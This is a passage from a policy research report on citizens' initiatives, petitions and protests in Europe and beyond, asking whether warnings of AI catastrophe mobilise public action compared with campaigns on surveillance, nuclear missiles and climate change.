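The kind of harm probably mattered more. People rarely know when a camera has identified them, whereas the owners of *The Crew* knew what they had lost. Digital rights groups also tend to be small and staffed by lawyers and policy specialists, without the large memberships of the animal charities, so even a broad coalition of them may reach few people.

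The signature form may have been another obstacle, because it required people who worry about surveillance to give their identity details to a public authority. It is unclear how many gave up at that step.

The coalition also had less need of a million signatures once the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, two months after collection began. The proposal already included a ban on live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions. The groups could then seek a stronger ban by lobbying Parliament, whether or not the initiative succeeded.

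### Did it influence the AI Act?

The initiative's formal procedure cannot have shaped the AI Act, because the initiative fell short of a million signatures and so got no hearing or reply. The signatures also cannot be why the Commission proposed a ban, because the Commission had raised the dangers of remote biometric identification in a white paper in February 2020, a year before anyone could sign.

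The wider campaign may have influenced Parliament, which voted in June 2023 for a ban without exceptions on live biometric identification in public places. This was close to what the coalition wanted. National governments then insisted on restoring exceptions for the police. The final Act, adopted in 2024, lets police use the technology to search for missing people and certain crime victims, prevent terrorist attacks and find suspects in serious crimes. It also lets them identify people from recorded footage, under stricter conditions than for most other AI systems.

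So the coalition got part of what it wanted through ordinary lawmaking. Its members had been lobbying throughout, and many politicians already opposed facial recognition for their own reasons, so it is impossible to say how much the initiative's 78,092 signatures helped. As with "People4Soil", the organisations behind the initiative were probably more useful than the number of signatures.

The case gives people campaigning on AI risk a reason to watch the legislative calendar, because even a failed initiative can give a coalition a common demand and some publicity while lawmakers are working on a relevant bill. But the groups involved might have achieved as much by lobbying on the bill without collecting signatures.

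### A domain name for AI

The Commission registered "Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance" on 6 October 2026. It is the only open initiative with AI in its title, but it has little to do with AI risk. The organisers want the EU to secure ".IA" as an internet domain, like ".eu" or ".fr". "IA" stands for artificial intelligence in French, Spanish and Italian.

The Brussels Times' *EU citizens push for sovereign AI governance with proposed “.IA” digital domain* (2026) lists three objectives for the proposal. The first is an EU framework for "high-trust digital spaces", with test environments for ethical AI. The second is for the EU to negotiate over the ".IA" domain with the International Organization for Standardization and the bodies that run the internet's naming system. The third is to build digital identity, algorithmic audits and data protection into how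 the domain works.

The text presents the domain as an asset of European digital sovereignty, according to InfoEUROPA's *La Comisión registra la Iniciativa Ciudadana Europea para dominios europeos soberanos* (2026). Its three objectives don't mention a victim or any harm that has already happened. To see why the proposal matters, a reader would need to know how domains work and why owning one would make AI more trustworthy.

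The .IA initiative had 1,206 signatures after nine days, about 130 a day. "Rights for Nature", an initiative to let citizens represent ecosystems, had 14,233 after two days. The .IA initiative still has time to collect more, but so far it shows only that putting AI in a title does not by itself attract many signatures.

### A social network run for the public

"European Public Social Network" is closer to a complaint ordinary users would recognise. On its website, the organisers call existing platforms a threat because of disinformation, fraud, the sharing of private data and fake accounts. They want a network that citizens would pay for and control, with transparent algorithms and less advertising. František Tichý, a political science graduate, and Lukáš Mikulecký, a student at Charles University in Prague, wrote the proposal and lead a student team.

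Under the proposal for a European social network, universities would build the network, an EU institution would operate it and independent bodies would supervise it. The organizers put the cost at about €1 per EU citizen per year, or roughly €450 million. heise online's *Citizen initiative for European social network takes first step* noted that they gave no detailed calculation and had not explained how the parts would fit together.

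The Commission found the first version of the initiative inadmissible in January 2026 because it did not ask for a legal act. The organisers rewrote it to request one, and the Commission registered the new version in March, according to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/583* (2026). The legal check was therefore a small obstacle. An AI group could make the same mistake by asking the Commission to "address" a danger without saying what law it should propose.

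Collection began on 1 September 2026. The counter on the organisers' website showed 22 signatures in late October, though that figure may be out of date. The organisers also wrongly state on the website that a million signatures would oblige the EU to act.

Both this initiative and the one on .IA ask the EU to build something new. Most successful initiatives asked it to stop something, which is usually easier to explain and gives people someone to oppose. But neither campaign has yet shown that it can reach a large audience, so their signature counts are weak evidence of how appealing their demands are.

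### Did the gamers follow their leaders?

"Stop Killing The Internet" is a better test of whether campaigners can mobilise the same audience for a second cause. The Stop Killing Games campaign and digital rights groups launched it as an international movement in June 2026. Signature collection for the initiative began on 25 August, just over a year after the videogames initiative closed.

The organisers want EU legislation to keep digital identity and age checks voluntary and protect people's privacy. They believe people should not have to identify themselves to use lawful online services unless this is strictly necessary, proportionate and provided for by law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 22.7.2026 on the request for registration* (2026) names Paul Diegel and Daniel Mönch as contact persons.

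The initiative's title, "No Digital ID & No Age Verification", goes further than its official text, which would allow some age checks but require services to accept anonymous or pseudonymous proof of age. The stronger wording may attract more signatures, but it could also leave supporters disappointed, because the Commission could reply that the EU's digital identity wallet is already voluntary under EU law.

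The organisers present identity checks as an intrusion into everyday life. In Open Rights Group's *Stop Killing the Internet* (2026), Moritz Katzner of Stop Killing Games compares the internet to a town hall that can become ugly, and says, "We would never demand identity papers at the door." The initiative's text, which Torbidoni quotes, responds to the objection that identity checks protect children by saying that Europe can protect them "without creating a permanent online identity".

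The table compares this initiative with four others on day 51. Only this initiative's figure is an exact count. The videogames range comes from European Citizens' Initiative Forum counts after one and two months, and the other three figures are estimates based on the assumption that each initiative collected signatures evenly over a longer period.

| Initiative | Signatures after 51 days | Basis |
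|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the EU–Israel agreement | About 400,000 | Average over first 11 weeks |
| Stop Destroying Videogames | 350,000 to 360,000 | Counts after one and two months |
| Stop Killing The Internet | 56,823 | Count on 15 October 2026 |
| Ban on conversion practices | About 38,000 | Average over first 11 months |
| Reclaim Your Face | About 7,500 | Average over whole collection |

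"Stop Killing The Internet" had about a sixth as many signatures as the videogames initiative had at the same age. Even if everyone who signed it had also signed the videogames initiative, only about 4% of the videogames signatories would have followed the organisers to the new cause. The true share is probably lower, since digital rights groups must have brought some supporters of their own.

The connection may still have helped. The initiative collected about 1,100 signatures a day, over seven times the average for Reclaim Your Face. This comparison overstates its success, because initiatives often collect signatures fastest at the start, but it had probably done better than a typical digital rights campaign.

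One reason so few gamers followed may be that the organisers could write only to those who had agreed to be contacted. To reach the rest, they needed the same YouTubers and streamers to take up the new cause. The cause itself may be another reason, since players had already lost games they had paid for, while many people have yet to face a compulsory identity check and some parents want stricter age checks.

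The coalition is also less useful for collecting signatures than it looks. It launched with 19 organisations from the UK, Europe, India, Australia and North America, eCommerceNews Australia reported. Several of the best known, including Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch, are British, and most of their supporters cannot sign because they are not EU nationals. The European Pirates, a political party that has long campaigned against online surveillance, also back the movement in *Stop Killing the Internet!*.

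Opposition to identity checks can attract far more people under other conditions. In the launch statement, Phil Booth of the British group NO2ID says 3 million people said no to digital ID in the UK. They were objecting to their own government's plan, on a petition site that collects much less personal information than an initiative does. It is unclear which difference mattered more.

At its average pace so far, "Stop Killing The Internet" would finish with about 400,000 signatures, but this forecast is unreliable because the initiatives on conversion practices and videogames both succeeded after months of slow growth. The organisers of "Stop Killing The Internet" have already seen a late surge save one initiative, and they have until August 2027 to try for another.

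### Ideas that lack organisers

Some proposed initiatives on AI have not reached registration. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum, an official website that helps organisers, lets users post ideas and vote on them.

| Idea | Posted or updated | Main request | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Responsibility act | November 2025 | Tax data centre pollution and cap the most powerful AI | 9 |
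| Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice and EU Regulation | January 2026 | Strengthen safeguards for AI in courts | 0 |
| Reclaim the Future | March 2026 | Protect workers and data, and fund public AI | 6 |

The first idea comes closest to a demand about catastrophic AI risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Responsibility act*, an anonymous ECI Forum User (2025) proposed a law to keep the most powerful AI from "recursive, uncontrolled learning". This seems to mean AI that improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Many researchers fear this process could move too fast for people to control.

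The author instead justifies the cap as a way to stop AI from taking over education, "ensuring teachers, not algorithms, guide our children's minds." So even the one proposal to limit self-improving AI relies on a familiar worry about schools. The author may have thought this would persuade more people, or may care more about schools than about losing control of AI.

*Reclaim the Future* (Ballarin, 2026) asks for much more, including a fund for workers who lose their jobs to automation, shorter working hours, legal control over personal data and publicly funded AI. Alessio Ballarin, who works in IT, had two co-organisers in March 2026 and needed five more from other EU countries. He was still looking in August. Another user advised him to search for volunteers on LinkedIn instead of waiting for them to find his post.

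In the comments on Ballarin's proposal, a user who said he was under 18 suggested stopping AI development for perhaps six months to prepare safety procedures in case AI tried to become independent of humans. Ballarin replied that a moratorium was "controversial but not naive", but he had not included one in the demands he posted. He also complained that the public underestimates how revolutionary AI will be.

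João Simas, a law student in Lisbon, takes a much narrower approach. *Artificial Intelligence in Legal Practice and EU Regulation* (Simas, 2026) calls for amending the AI Act so that courts using AI must ensure transparency and meaningful human oversight. Simas promised potential co-organisers that they would not have to campaign or raise funds at this stage. His precise demand would probably pass the registration check more easily than Ballarin's long list, but it seems unlikely to attract a million signatures.

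These ideas suggest that volunteers who already want to act on AI think first of jobs, schools, personal data and the courts. They come from only three people who chose to post on a little-known website, so they cannot show what Europeans in general want. The low vote counts are weaker evidence because few people saw the posts. Ballarin's page had the most views, at 1,768.

Fear of losing work to AI has also contributed to a registered initiative on another subject, unconditional basic income. Franz Schaefer, who is involved in the initiative, told Ballarin that progress in AI was part of the motivation. The Commission registered it on 7 July 2026. Two earlier basic income initiatives collected 285,041 and 276,233 signatures, each more than any digital initiative in the table except the one on videogames. If the new initiative collects many more, worry about AI and jobs will be one possible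 reason.

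## Have distant or catastrophic dangers drawn mass signatures elsewhere?

Distant or catastrophic dangers have drawn mass signatures outside the EU procedure at least twice. In the early 1980s, several million West Germans signed the Krefeld Appeal against new nuclear missiles. In the winter of 2018–19, about two million people in France backed L'Affaire du siècle ("the case of the century"), a lawsuit over climate change. No authority checked either total.

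The two cases show that warnings of catastrophe can mobilise people, but not how often they do, because failed petitions are much harder to find.

### The Krefeld Appeal

In its Dual-Track Decision of December 1979, NATO agreed to negotiate with the Soviet Union over medium-range nuclear missiles. If the talks failed, it would station new American missiles in West Germany and at least one other country by autumn 1983, as *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* explains.

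About 1,000 invited people met in Krefeld in November 1980 and appealed to the West German government to withdraw its consent to the missiles. *The Krefeld Appeal* (1980), in the English text from German History in Documents and Images, warns of a "suicidal arms race" and an "intolerable risk" to the peoples of Europe. The danger was catastrophic, but the main demand was only that one government reject two kinds of missile.

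A broader demand about the same danger drew far less support. From 1978, a Protestant group called Living Without Armaments asked West Germans to pledge that they wanted to live without the protection of weapons. Nehring and Ziemann (2011), in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?*, report that it had about 25,000 pledges by 1983. Peace campaigners claim about 200 times as many signatures for the Krefeld Appeal. The pledge also asked more of the people making it, and the group had a smaller network, so the breadth of the demand can't explain the whole gap.

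The main organiser was the German Peace Union, a small party close to the West German Communists. Udo Baron studied East German files for a 2003 article published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the Christian Democrats. He found that the party had rented the hall months before its board officially decided to hold the meeting. A government paper published by the West German parliament quotes a letter in which one of the party's regional branches explained that the meeting was not supposed to be a party event, so the organisers wanted prominent people to sign the invitation too.

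They recruited Gert Bastian, a general who had just resigned his command, and Petra Kelly, a leader of the Greens. Baron thinks the two helped the appeal reach people whom earlier communist-backed alliances had not. But suspicion of communist influence put some people off. Social Democrats launched a parallel appeal a month later to distance themselves from it, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Bielefeld Appeal* (1980).

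Nehring and Ziemann point out that the Soviet Union and East Germany had tried to influence West German politics since the country was founded, so these attempts cannot explain why so many people joined in during the 1980s. Many non-communists knew they were working with communists and chose to do so anyway.

NaturFreunde's *Frankfurter Appell* (2020), a text by peace campaigners, claims more than five million supporters for the Krefeld Appeal, or about one West German in twelve. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the signature lists went through the office of the campaign's manager, Josef Weber. But other evidence makes a total in the millions plausible. About 300,000 people rallied in Bonn in October 1981, and about a million rallied across the country in October 1983. In surveys, 2.7% of West German adults described themselves as active in the peace movement and 45% as potential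 activists.

The signatures did not stop the missiles. On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag approved 108 Pershing II and 96 cruise missiles, according to the historian Gassert, and the first arrived within days. The Christian Democrats, who strongly supported the missiles, had won the March election. *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement* (Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues) cites a journalist who commented at the time that voters cared more about economic and social issues, and that nuclear doomsday scenarios could not decide an election.

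The movement may have had more influence later. The same election brought the Greens into parliament for the first time. In the second half of the decade, the government thought it could not face another public debate about modernising short-range missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles. Historians disagree about whether Western firmness or the growing rejection of nuclear weapons contributed more to the agreement.

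### A date and a place

Nuclear war had been possible for decades, so the danger alone cannot explain why millions of people signed in the early 1980s. NATO's decision meant that missiles would be stationed in their own country, and it gave them until autumn 1983 to change their government's mind.

The appeal mentions neither the deadline nor any particular base. Campaigners later tied the issue to specific places by blockading depots near Mutlangen and Heilbronn and declaring nuclear-free zones in their own neighbourhoods. Novelists and film-makers also set nuclear war in ordinary small towns. Nehring and Ziemann conclude that many activists joined because they felt that security decisions might affect them personally.

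The movement made the danger local, but some of its language was still openly apocalyptic. Christian groups in particular warned that humanity was about to destroy itself, and one veteran Catholic pacifist said the "survival of humankind" was at stake.

Besides the date and place, hostility to American policy also attracted signers, uniting groups that otherwise had little in common. In a 1982 survey, 43% of West Germans thought the Reagan government too hard-line towards the Eastern bloc, and some people may have signed against Reagan as much as against nuclear war. We cannot tell from the signature total whether a recognisable opponent or a deadline mattered more.

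### L'Affaire du siècle

On 18 December 2018 four French organisations announced that they would sue the state for doing too little about climate change. They were Notre Affaire à Tous, Greenpeace France, Oxfam France and the foundation created by Nicolas Hulot, a former environment minister. They asked the public to support the case by signing a petition.

The petition had a million signatures after two days, according to Green European Journal's *Everybody's Survival*. That is more than all ten EU initiatives about large-scale dangers combined. Outside's *Climat : la carence de l'État reconnue dans l'Affaire du Siècle* reported that it had passed two million by 11 January 2019 and had 2.3 million two years later.

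These totals come from the organisers' own online counter. In Notre Affaire à Tous' *Two million signatures in support of French climate litigation* (2019), the evidence for the second million is a screenshot. Even if a quarter of those signatures were false or duplicated, 1.5 million would remain.

The organisers presented climate change as a failure by the French state. Their press kit, published by the Fondation pour la Nature et l'Homme, described similar lawsuits abroad. A Dutch court had ordered the country's government to cut emissions faster, and 25 young Colombians had won a ruling on deforestation. These rulings gave supporters reason to think such a lawsuit might succeed.

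Billions of people contribute to climate change, so most climate campaigns have trouble saying who should answer for it. A lawsuit solves this problem by naming a defendant that has a duty, and a court can rule that the defendant has broken that duty. The petition also didn't ask people to accept a new tax, unlike several of the EU climate initiatives.

L'Affaire du Siècle also published statements from people already harmed by extreme weather. Magali Duranville, a teacher on the Caribbean island of Saint-Martin, described living without a roof for a long time after Hurricane Irma in 2017 and sending her children to mainland France for school. Her account portrayed climate change as a present harm with a recognisable victim. But few of the people who signed in the first two days can have read it.

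The launch video, in which film stars such as Juliette Binoche and Marion Cotillard explained the case, had more than eight million views on Facebook, according to a press release from the Fondation pour la Nature et l'Homme. Hulot's recent resignation from the government had also drawn attention to its climate record. As with the EU initiatives that celebrities rescued, the sudden publicity makes it impossible to tell how much the framing contributed to the signature count.

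### Climate against fuel prices

Notre Affaire à Tous says the climate petition collected far more signatures than an online petition for lower fuel prices, which a woman who became a leading figure in the "yellow vest" protests had started earlier in 2018. This is only a rough comparison between a climate warning and a consumer grievance, because it covers two petitions in one country.

The fuel protesters got what they wanted much sooner. President Macron withdrew a planned fuel tax increase after weeks of unrest and heavy damage, days before the climate petition began, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *L'Affaire du Siècle*. The climate petitioners got a video from the ecology minister saying he shared their impatience, according to The Connexion's *1.8million demand France act on climate change*. A year later, Oxfam France (2019) and its partners complained that the state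 had still not taken any decision that matched the scale of the problem.

The organisations behind the petition had more success in court. Sortiraparis' *Petition* reports that in early 2021 judges in Paris held the state liable for failing to act on climate change and ordered it to pay the organisations a symbolic one euro. That October the court also ordered the government to make up for its excess emissions by the end of 2022. The organisations could have brought the same case without any signatures, so the petition probably helped mainly by generating publicity.

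### What 26,000 Europeans did when asked to sign

Both petitions had favourable publicity, whose effect a survey experiment can remove. Giebler and colleagues surveyed 25,904 people, about 1,000 in most EU countries and fewer in the smallest. They found the most support for a right-wing petition on migration, and also gathered evidence on climate and the cost of living.

According to the project's design slides, *political participation in the EU*, each person would see one of four petitions, chosen at random. They would have to type the code "EU2024" to open it, and could then sign anonymously with one click. The researchers promised to send the overall results to members of the European Parliament, so signing was a real political act, but it took much less effort than signing an initiative.

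The last two columns below show the researchers' estimates for people at either end of a scale measuring their views on the issue.

| The EU needs to... | Signed | Strongest opponents | Strongest supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly limit immigration | 25.9% | 19% | 33% |
| Keep energy costs low, even if it misses climate goals | 21.6% | 20% | 25% |
| Fight climate change harder, even if energy costs rise for everyone | 18.4% | 13% | 24% |
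| Create safe routes that allow more immigration | 18.4% | 16% | 22% |

The petition for cheap energy beat the one for climate action by about three percentage points. With about 6,500 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence for the claim about consumers, because the researchers assigned the petitions at random.

The petitions for climate action and low energy costs did almost equally well among their strongest supporters. The energy petition led mainly because it won over more people from the other side. An estimated 20% of those who most wanted to put climate ahead of economic growth signed for low energy costs, while 13% of those who most wanted to put growth first signed for climate action. An appeal about household bills may therefore reach people who disagree with its politics.

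The climate petition's wording limits what campaigners can conclude from this result. It said that people would pay more, which few real climate petitions do, and it didn't describe a catastrophe. The result may show only that people dislike paying more. L'Affaire du siècle avoided that problem by asking the state to obey the law.

The share of people who signed, averaged over the four petitions, ranged from 12% in Finland to 30% in Malta. France, where L'Affaire du siècle had been so successful, was among the lowest at 17%. A country's general readiness to sign is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular campaign will do there.

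National characteristics explained little of this variation. Giebler and colleagues tested four of them against each petition, looking only at people who agreed with the petition they saw. Just one of the sixteen results was clearly different from zero. Supporters of climate action were more likely to sign in countries with greater climate grievances, with a gap of about nine points between the lowest and highest levels of grievance. This fits the idea that people act on dangers close to home, but one such result in sixteen tests could easily arise by chance.

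### What an AI campaign could copy

AI campaigners could make the danger feel near, as these petitions did, by tying it to a date, a place or a defendant. The date could be that of a vote on a law, the place a planned data centre, and the defendant a company or government that had broken a specific duty. Campaigners could do this without hiding the catastrophe they are worried about.

The movements behind the petitions would be much harder to copy. Almost 700 groups supported the 1981 Bonn rally, and the peace movement drew on churches, trade unions and a decade of protest against nuclear power. The French organisers included the national branches of Greenpeace and Oxfam. Each campaign worked in one country and mostly in one language, while an EU initiative must reach the threshold in seven countries.

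The easier signing process probably matters less in these two countries than elsewhere, because German and French citizens can sign an EU initiative without an identity number. But the form still requires more information than many people will enter after watching a two-minute video, so neither total is a forecast of how many signatures an initiative would collect.

Signatures gathered that quickly may not produce a lasting movement either. *Mapping the e-petition ecosystem through Social Media* (2026) studied calls on X to sign petitions in the EU's seven most widely spoken languages and found that this activism was short-lived and tied to single issues. Only a small share of the people involved kept it up.

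Finally, people already believed in these dangers. West Germans in 1980 knew what a nuclear bomb had done to Hiroshima, and French people in 2018 had heard about climate change for decades and lived through heatwaves. The organisers had to persuade them that a particular decision mattered, but not that the danger was real. People warning of an AI catastrophe have no comparable disaster to point to, and having a date or a defendant to campaign around will do little to persuade those who doubt that the danger exists.

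## Do warnings of AI catastrophe move people to act?

Warnings of AI catastrophe make people slightly more worried, but so far few people have acted on them. Most Americans and Europeans tell pollsters that some aspect of AI worries them, and most want governments to control AI. Yet PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, drew only about 1,000 people to what it called its largest rally.

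Worry about AI, support for regulating it and action are easily confused. Someone can tell an interviewer that AI frightens them and that the government should restrict it, and then do nothing about it. An initiative needs a million people to enter their identity details, so a high figure in a poll is weak evidence that one would succeed.

### How worried are people?

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. A year earlier, 50% had been more concerned than excited, so that share hardly changed during a year of very rapid progress in AI.

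That question doesn't mention any particular danger. When pollsters ask more specific questions, people often say they are worried about their livelihoods. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

AI ranked close to the top of a list of worries in the European Parliament's autumn 2025 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion surveys. Hess (2026) reports that 72% of respondents were highly worried about wars near the EU's borders and 69% about disinformation. About as many were highly worried about fake content made with AI, according to Evangelical Focus' *7 in 10 Europeans ‘highly worried’ about disinformation and fake AI-created content*. In Ireland, 75% were highly worried about AI fakes, according to the European Parliament's *Irish optimism shines despite global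 challenges in new EU survey*.

Fake pictures and videos are a present harm that many people have seen, so these figures are weak evidence of how many people fear losing control of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is a better source. It draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of France, Germany, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Based on this survey and earlier polls, it puts concern about loss of control at around 60%. In the five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. So when pollsters raise the subject, roughly as many people seem to worry about loss of control as about more familiar harms.

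People in the same five countries nevertheless ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Similarly, many Eurobarometer respondents were highly worried about AI fakes, but they most wanted the European Parliament to work on inflation, jobs and defence.

Small differences in a question can also change the result a great deal, as polling on children's safety online shows. The European Commission (2026) reports that 92% of Europeans consider protecting children online a priority. In June 2026, another Eurobarometer survey asked nearly 26,000 people, "How concerned are you about the following risks children face on social media?" Cyberbullying ranked first, with 71% concerned, including 32% who were only "somewhat" concerned, according to CADE's *Eurobarometer shows strong EU concern over children's online safety*. Ranking AI dangers by comparing percentages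 from different polls would therefore be a mistake.

### Support for regulation

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

The poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents said keeping AI under human control was "extremely" or "very" important. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

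This result counts against the idea that the public dismisses loss of control as science fiction. But people rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important. The poll didn't measure whether people thought AI mattered more than the cost of living, or what they would give up to keep AI under control. "Human control" is also a broad phrase, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot that denies an insurance claim, and others of human extinction.

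Support is similar in Europe, where 69% want more control of AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. But 74% also want the EU to help European companies develop their own AI tools. Many people must therefore want both, which suggests that people can support regulation without supporting a pause.

Campaigners' own polls warrant more caution. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten US voters back human oversight of AI. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February. It asked them to choose between opposing statements, so the result depends on how attractive the pollster made the alternative.

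People answering any of these questions could support a rule without giving anything up. When Giebler and colleagues offered Europeans a climate petition that mentioned higher energy costs, only 18.4% signed, even though signing took one click. American voters who want AI regulated also have no obvious party to vote for, since 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

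Some critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run in February, May and June 2024. All participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

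Participants were randomly assigned to groups. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

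The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column shows whether the effect remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | Yes |
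| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | No |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | No |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | No |

The extinction headlines raised belief in AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is small but noticeable for a few minutes' reading. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms lower. This effect did not appear in the larger June experiment. Participants in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

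So warning of extinction probably doesn't make the public care less about other AI harms. But participants saw the headlines only once, so the experiment can't show what years of such coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, adds that extinction stories might still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention even if they don't distract the public.

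Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Campaigners would find that result the most useful, but the main article reports only the effects on opinions.

### Which message do people choose?

Trippenbach and colleagues compared catastrophe directly with other themes by testing 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They made the messages as similar in length as they could.

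They used maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. The method avoids a common problem with rating scales, where many people give everything a high score.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Extinction came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that concrete, immediate harms mobilise people and extinction does not.

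Their test supports a narrower conclusion, about which messages people prefer when they have to choose. It doesn't measure whether any of them would make someone sign a petition. Every test of this kind produces a winner, even if none of the messages would persuade anybody to act. The researchers also work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, though they are open about the test's limits.

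Wording also seems to have mattered more than they suggest when they argue that the theme decides how well a message does. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real, pulled down the average for its theme. People picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. With only three messages per theme, a better sentence about extinction might have changed the ranking.

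An average preference is also a poor guide to whether an initiative could succeed, because a million signatures is only about one for every 450 people in the EU. A message that most people dislike could still reach that number if it strongly moved a small minority. In their five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible audience of this kind, which they call "World Guardians". These people often sign petitions, worry about society more than about their own jobs, and see AI as adding to dangers such as war and climate change.

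### What people have signed

The most popular appeal about AI catastrophe is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It had more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October, and a later list from the institute shows 134,015.

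That is a large number for a warning about AI but a small one for a worldwide appeal with so much publicity. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names signatories as different as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry. Major news organisations in several countries covered the launch. The institute checks email addresses and removes duplicates, but it doesn't need to match signatories to an official register. By comparison, the French climate petition L'Affaire du siècle, which was also online and had famous supporters, passed a million signatures in two days.

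PauseAI had much less reach. Its petition on Change.org, where people can sign in less than a minute, asked governments to take safety seriously again at international AI summits. On 12 February 2026, a few days before the summit in India, PauseAI Global announced in *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) that the petition had passed 1,000 signatures across several countries.

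The two appeals had similar aims, but one received more than 100 times as many signatures. Fame and news coverage are the obvious explanation. Similarly, the initiatives on videogames and conversion practices gained most of their signatures after celebrities shared them.

Petitions about present harms have not done better when nobody promoted them. The British parliament's website allows a rough comparison, because anyone can start a petition there under the same rules:

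- A petition on the UK Parliament site for an international approach to superintelligence had 63 signatures.
- A petition to protect jobs from AI had 101, according to Firkins (2026), in *Review and Regulate AI to Protect Jobs and Prevent Mass Unemployment*.
- UK Parliament's *Require browsers & social media to include AI off switch*, the nearest of the four to a consumer complaint, had 42.
- UK Parliament's *Require AI tools marketed as companions or thinking aids*, which asks for health warnings, had 32.

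The petitions were at different stages when these signatures were counted, so their order means little. All four were far short of the 10,000 signatures that would oblige the government to respond. Jobs may be the strongest theme in a message test, but the theme did not help a petition that hardly anyone had heard of.

Some campaigns about present harms rely on prominent signatories rather than large numbers. "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which opposes training AI on artists' work without permission, had around 800 signatories, including members of the band R.E.M., according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*.

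### Who came to the protests?

Attending a protest takes much more effort than signing online, and the numbers are correspondingly small.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Main concern | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Brussels | Catastrophic risk | About 100 |
| 28 February | London | Mixed | Up to 500 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | The AI race | About two dozen |
| 21 November | London | Catastrophic risk | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
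| 5 December | London | Mixed, including data centres | Hundreds |

The Brussels protest followed a meeting in the European Parliament where members discussed the danger of losing control of AI, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The protesters wanted the EU to start negotiations on a global treaty to pause development of the most advanced systems. PauseAI had scheduled the protest for a Monday afternoon, at the end of a three-day conference for its volunteers. Many of the 100 people were therefore probably committed activists who had travelled to Brussels for the conference, so the turnout is weak evidence of how many people the message could attract from the wider public.

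Five days later, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched past the offices of AI companies in London. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says the crowd's concerns included safety, labour, democracy and art. PauseAI had expected more than 100 people, and the highest turnout estimate, in Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026), is 500.

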